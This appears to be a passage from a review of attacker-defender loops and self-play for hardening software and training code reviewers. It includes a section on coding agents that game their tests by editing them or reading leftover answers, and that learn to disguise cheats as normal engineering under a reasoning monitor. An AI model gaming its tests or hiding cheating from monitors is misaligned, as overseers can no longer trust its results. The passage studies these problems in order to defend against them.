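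Organisations usually install an update on a few machines first, in case it breaks something. That is still sensible, but for systems that strangers can reach over the internet, each stage of the rollout should last hours instead of days, with a quick way to undo the change. Organisations also shouldn't postpone an update just because its maker considers an attack unlikely. Microsoft had put 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in its two lowest categories for likelihood of exploitation, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them.

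Some medical devices and factory controllers can be updated only during planned maintenance. Until then, their owners need to protect them in other ways, such as disconnecting them from the internet or switching off the affected feature.

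## Attacker-defender loops that harden code

A fresh attack on a patched program often finds a gap that the old exploit missed. Repeating the attack after each patch creates a loop that can leave the program with fewer flaws. The loop can also improve the written instructions that a coding agent reads, so that the agent's next program starts with fewer flaws. Or it can update the weights of a model that writes or reviews code, which should then do better on programs outside its training data. A fixed set of tests takes far fewer resources to run than an opponent that adapts, so a team needs to know whether the opponent improves on the results of fixed tests.

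### Hardening one program

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, left both agents' weights alone and changed only the program. They chose ten vulnerabilities in a small pharmacy-management application written in PHP, a language for websites, and ran it in a sealed environment. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacking agent probes the running application, with up to 30 turns to find and exploit a flaw.
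2. It writes a report that names the file, quotes the faulty code and explains the cause.
3. The defending agent reads the report and the source code, writes a patch and restarts the application. If the first patch fails, it can try up to three more times.
4. A test checks whether the attack still works and whether the application still does its job.

The next round starts from the patched application. Neither agent remembers earlier rounds, so the program itself carries all the progress.

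The loop stops when neither agent produces a new finding, when the repair step fails to run, when the number of vulnerabilities stays the same for three rounds, or after five rounds. None of these rules shows that the program is secure, because a loop stuck with two open flaws can stop in the same way as one that has fixed everything.

By the fifth round, the application resisted attacks on 90% of the flaws and still worked. For comparison, Huang and colleagues had cooperating agents secure the same application without an attacker. In up to 60% of cases, those agents blocked the attack only by breaking part of the application, for example by deleting important files. The loop with an attacker broke nothing. It also processed 18% less text, probably because the defender knew from the attacker's reports where to look.

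Ten flaws in one small application are very little evidence, since a single flaw moves the result by ten percentage points. The experiment also doesn't show that the attacker has to return after each patch, because the comparison group had no attacker's reports. One good set of reports at the start might have worked as well. The total number of successful exploits did rise from five to seven over the rounds, but the attacker might also have found the last two with more time on the unpatched application.

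The researchers ran a similar loop on the written rules of a filter that protects a chatbot. After four rounds, the filter stopped the attacker on 45% of harmful requests, up from none, and a successful attack took about 11 attempts on average instead of 1.5.

### Learning from one's own flaws

Fixing a program doesn't stop an agent from writing the same flaw into the next one. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, tested this with Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, three coding agents that all ran on the same open-weight model. Each agent wrote code that worked but failed a security test, then saw the failing test and tried to fix the code. The fixes succeeded 85.7% of the time. In a new session, the agent received another task prone to the same type of flaw. The agents reintroduced the flaw in 26.7% of runs, about as often as agents that had never encountered it (27.5%).

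The agents could have saved notes for later sessions, but none did so without being asked. When the researchers told them to write down what they had learned, recurrence fell to 15.0%. Many notes described only the task the agent had just fixed, so they helped less on other tasks with the same type of flaw.

The researchers' method improves a library of security principles that the agent can consult on every task. It starts from published advice for human programmers and repeats four steps:

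1. Run the agent on the training tasks and collect the code that is insecure or doesn't work.
2. Work out how the library failed. A principle may be missing, or the agent may not have read it, may have misapplied it, or may have applied it so strictly that the code rejects valid input.
3. Draft a change that describes a kind of code instead of one task. It states when the principle applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow.
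4. Run the agent again with the old and new libraries. Keep the change only if the new runs favour it and the share of working code doesn't fall clearly more than three points below that of an agent with no library.

On kinds of task the library had not learned from, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80–82% to 97.1–98.5%. Recurrence after a fix fell to 11.5%. The security figures exclude code that didn't work, which was about half of all the code with or without the library. Of all the code Codex wrote, 50.6% was both working and secure, up from 41.7%.

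The security tests stayed the same throughout this process, so a loop can produce a sizeable improvement without an attacker that adapts. But each task tested for only one type of flaw, and "secure" means that the code passed that test. One principle, which told the agent how to fill in templates, also did harm outside the tasks it came from. On a set of web-page tasks, runs that consulted it failed their ordinary tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for the other runs.

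The method also made no significant difference on tasks in large, real projects. With a library learned from such tasks, 13.0% of Codex's working code was secure, compared with 13.5% without any library. Guo and colleagues found that about half of the failed tasks they examined required knowledge of how the project enforces security. The agent made a median of 108 tool calls per task, up from nine on the smaller tasks, and made most of its edits long after it had last read a principle. A reviewer that inspects each finished change would at least avoid this last problem.

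### Training attackers and reviewers together

Pahwa and colleagues trained such reviewers as defenders, with four attackers and four defenders learning in the same run. All eight share one frozen coding model with 7 billion weights, and each has its own small set of extra weights.

The attacker receives an ordinary development task, such as adding a filter to a list of notes, along with a type of flaw and a place in a real application where that flaw is possible. It writes a patch that completes the task and hides the flaw. In 30% of cases, it must write a harmless patch of similar size instead. The defender reads the patch and the files it touches, then says whether the patch is flawed and how confident it is.

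A program then builds the patched application and checks that the existing tests pass and the new feature works. It also runs exploits, which must succeed if the patch is meant to be flawed and fail if it is meant to be harmless. The attacker gets no reward for a patch that fails any of these checks, so it can't win by breaking the application or by writing code that only looks dangerous. Analyzing the code without running it would have been less reliable. In a sample of 600 patches, a tool that works this way wrongly flagged 18.3% of the patches that no exploit could trigger and missed 4.6% of the patches that an exploit could trigger.

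If the patch passes, the attacker's reward is:

reward = 1 − the defenders' average confidence in the correct answer

The defender's reward rises with its confidence in the correct answer and is larger for the rarer kind of patch. Since 70% of patches are flawed and 30% are harmless, a fully confident correct answer earns 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 on a flawed patch and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 on a harmless one. A defender that flags everything averages 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.5, and one that passes everything averages 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5. One that is always right averages 1. A small extra penalty discourages false alarms.

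A low reward may mean that the attacker did badly or only that the case was hard. To tell these apart, two attackers work on the same case and face the same defenders. In the researchers' worked example, the four defenders are on average 68% confident that the first attacker's patch is flawed and 32% confident about the second's, so the attackers' rewards are 0.32 and 0.68. Training scores each attacker by its reward minus the other's, which gives −0.36 for the first and +0.36 for the second. The case's difficulty affects both rewards and cancels out. Two defenders then review the same saved patch and learn from the same kind of comparison. Comparing each agent with a peer on the same case gave a final accuracy 2.3 points higher than comparing it with an average over different cases.

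Every 50 rounds, the procedure removes the weakest attacker or defender, taking into account how much each differs from the others. It then adds a slightly altered copy of a stronger one, or a blend of two, as a replacement.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed patches the reviewer flags and the share of harmless patches it passes. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Reviewer | Application used in training | Four unseen applications |
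|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised training on known flaws | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with written lessons, no training | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Trained against a frozen attacker | Not given | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one defender, both learning | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four attackers and four defenders, all learning | 87.0% | 64.8% |

Letting the attackers learn raised the result on unseen applications by 4 points, from 60.8% with a frozen attacker. A single learning attacker paired with a single learning defender did only 0.6 points better than the frozen attacker, so most of the benefit seems to depend on having several of each. Pahwa and colleagues found a similar effect when they used the method to train a guard against jailbreaks. The final attacker succeeded 18.6% of the time against a guard trained with a frozen attacker, and 9.3% of the time against one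 trained with attackers that kept learning.

The researchers also checked that both sides had improved. By the end, the original defenders missed 37% of the attackers' patches, up from 19%. The current defenders missed about 14% throughout, so a team that tracked only that figure might have concluded that neither side was learning.

The reviewer's accuracy of 64.8% is still not high. A simple program based on the size of a patch and whether it changed security checks such as "is this user an administrator?" scored 57.9%, so some of the reviewer's accuracy may come from noticing changes to security checks.

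In a harder test, VulnGym, an agent must find publicly reported flaws in whole projects, identifying both where outside data enters and the line where it does damage. A version of the reviewer built on a model with 9 billion weights found 23 of 172 flaws. The same model found seven without training and ten after supervised training. That is progress, but the reviewer still missed 149 flaws. It found one of the 31 hardest, while the best published agent found seven.

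### Why most alerts may be false

The accuracy tests used equal numbers of flawed and harmless patches, but in everyday work most changes are harmless. Pahwa and colleagues show how much this matters. On the application used in training, their reviewer catches 84% of flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 changes:

| | 5% of changes are flawed | 1% of changes are flawed |
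|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 50 | 10 |
| True alerts (84% of flawed changes) | 42 | 8.4 |
| False alerts (10% of harmless changes) | 95 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 30.7% | 7.8% |

On unseen applications, the reviewer catches only 53% of flawed changes at the same false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that point to real flaws then falls to about 22% in the first case and 5% in the second.

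Reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are correct much more than catching more flaws does. If 5% of changes are flawed and a reviewer also flags 10% of the sound ones, only 34.5% of its alerts would be correct even if it caught every flaw. Cutting false alarms to 1% instead of catching more flaws would raise that share to about 82%. A team can get part of this benefit by having an agent try to write an exploit for each alert and showing people the confirmed ones first. Before relying on a reviewer, the team should also estimate how many of its own changes are flawed, because a reviewer that is useful in one project can produce mostly false alarms in another where flaws are rarer.

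### Self-play for writing secure code

Self-play can also train the model that writes the code. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with examples of secure code. Another language model marks the points where a programmer could easily make an insecure choice, such as using a copying function that doesn't check whether the data will fit. At each marked point, the previous version of the model writes a continuation. Training then uses the same kind of pairwise loss as Paulus and colleagues to make the new version more likely to produce the secure original and less likely to produce the continuation. The new version becomes the opponent for the next round.

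This opponent isn't trying to win. It only supplies mistakes that the model was recently making, and Chen and colleagues say explicitly that the set-up is not a zero-sum contest. They tested it on 121 Python prompts, using a tool that looks for known security problems without running the code:

| Training of CodeLlama, 7 billion weights | Replies that passed the security checks |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
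| Supervised training on secure code | 57.0% |
| Self-play without marked points | 69.6% |
| SafeCoder, an earlier method | 73.7% |
| Self-play with marked points | 75.8% |

Self-play clearly beat supervised training, but the lead over SafeCoder amounts to two or three prompts. The model's general coding ability hardly changed.

As the model improves, its continuations contain fewer flaws, so it learns less from them. The method doesn't reward the opponent for finding harder mistakes, whereas the population experiment does reward its attackers for this. The method also did worse on memory errors whose cause and effect are far apart in the program, because no single marked point captures both.

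### Repairing tests that agents exploit

All of these loops rely on a grader, and an agent that trains on test results has a reason to attack the tests. It may edit them, read answers that somebody left in the project folder, or change how the program compares results. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, treat the agent in training as the attacker and the tests and their surroundings as the software to patch:

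1. The agent attempts a task and keeps its reward, even if it cheated.
2. Automatic checks look for cheating in every attempt that passed. They examine what the code did when it ran and ignore how the agent explained it.
3. If they find something suspicious, another model proposes a repair to the test set-up.
4. The system accepts the repair only if the task and its scored tests remain intact, the cheat now fails, and known good solutions still pass.
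5. It also tries the repair on similar projects, after checking that the repair doesn't damage them.

Punishing an agent for cheating can teach it to hide the cheating, which is a reason to let it keep the reward. When a monitor read the agent's reasoning and penalised cheating, the agent learned to present its cheats as normal engineering, and cheated slightly more than with no defence.

The acceptance checks also guard against false alarms. If the system mistakes an honest solution for a cheat, a repair would have to make that solution fail while letting equally good solutions pass to be accepted. During training, the checks rejected all 448 repairs that began with such a mistake.

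| Defence | Attempts that cheated, average over training | New tasks solved honestly within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads the reasoning | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from the checks on running code | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Repairs before training, not copied to other projects | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repairs before training, copied to similar projects | 0.05% | 41.7% |
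| Repairs during training, not copied to other projects | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repairs during training, copied to similar projects | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Penalties from reliable checks also stopped the cheating, but they sometimes fell on honest solutions that ran slowly, and the agent learned less. Repairing during training can fix new loopholes that the agent exposes as it gets better at finding them. Two kinds of loophole escaped every repair made beforehand. On its own, repairing during training raised the share of new tasks solved from 20.8% to 44.2%, and copying repairs raised it to 41.7%. Doing both raised it to 46.7%, only three more of the 120 tasks than repairing during training.

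The agent was a small model that Lu and colleagues had first trained on 3,000 examples of cheating, so 36.9% isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary model would cheat. When they started the repairs after a model had learned to cheat, it stopped cheating on the repaired tasks within two training steps but still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts on new tasks with unrepaired tests. Teams should therefore check the tests before training as well as during it.

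### How far software resembles a board game

Self-play worked in board games partly because the rules always determined the winner, games were easy to repeat, the rules stayed the same, and players had a limited choice of moves. Code meets some of these conditions.

A successful exploit shows almost conclusively that the attacker won. This is an advantage over Self-RedTeam, in which a classifier that makes mistakes decides the winner. But a failed exploit is much weaker evidence that the code is secure. When Pahwa and colleagues had 60 of the supposedly harmless patches checked by hand, two arguably weakened security in ways that none of the exploit programs tested.

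Repeating the attacker-defender loop is practical but takes substantial computing time. One training run produced 2,000 patches in about eight hours on a machine with four graphics processors, and building and testing the application took most of that time. TD-Gammon, by contrast, could learn from 200,000 games.

The rules stay the same only if the researchers keep the software unchanged. They trained on an old version of a bookmark manager, which its developers have since rebuilt with different technology. A reviewer for a project still in development would need new training cases as the code changed.

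The biggest difference from a game is the attacker's choice of moves. Code can contain any kind of mistake, but the researchers had to decide in advance which types to include, because each type needs its own exploit program. They also told the attacker where to put the flaw. The attacker therefore learned to hide known types of flaw and never looked for new ones. It couldn't earn a reward for a flaw that depends on several steps or builds up over several patches.

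Surrounding a large ring of stones was always legal in Go, so an attacker that trained for long enough could discover KataGo's weakness, even though self-play had not. In the code loop, an attacker that finds an unlisted type of flaw gets no reward, no matter how long it trains, until somebody writes a new exploit program for that type.

Widening the list seems to help. When the researchers added six applications and five types of flaw in business rules, such as missing permission checks and price tampering, accuracy on unseen applications rose from 64.8% to 67.6%. Most of the gain was in spotting missing permission checks, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 69.0%. The 2.8-point overall gain is not much smaller than the 4 points from letting the attackers learn, so a team that already has a working loop may do as well to write exploit programs for flaws the loop can't yet detect.
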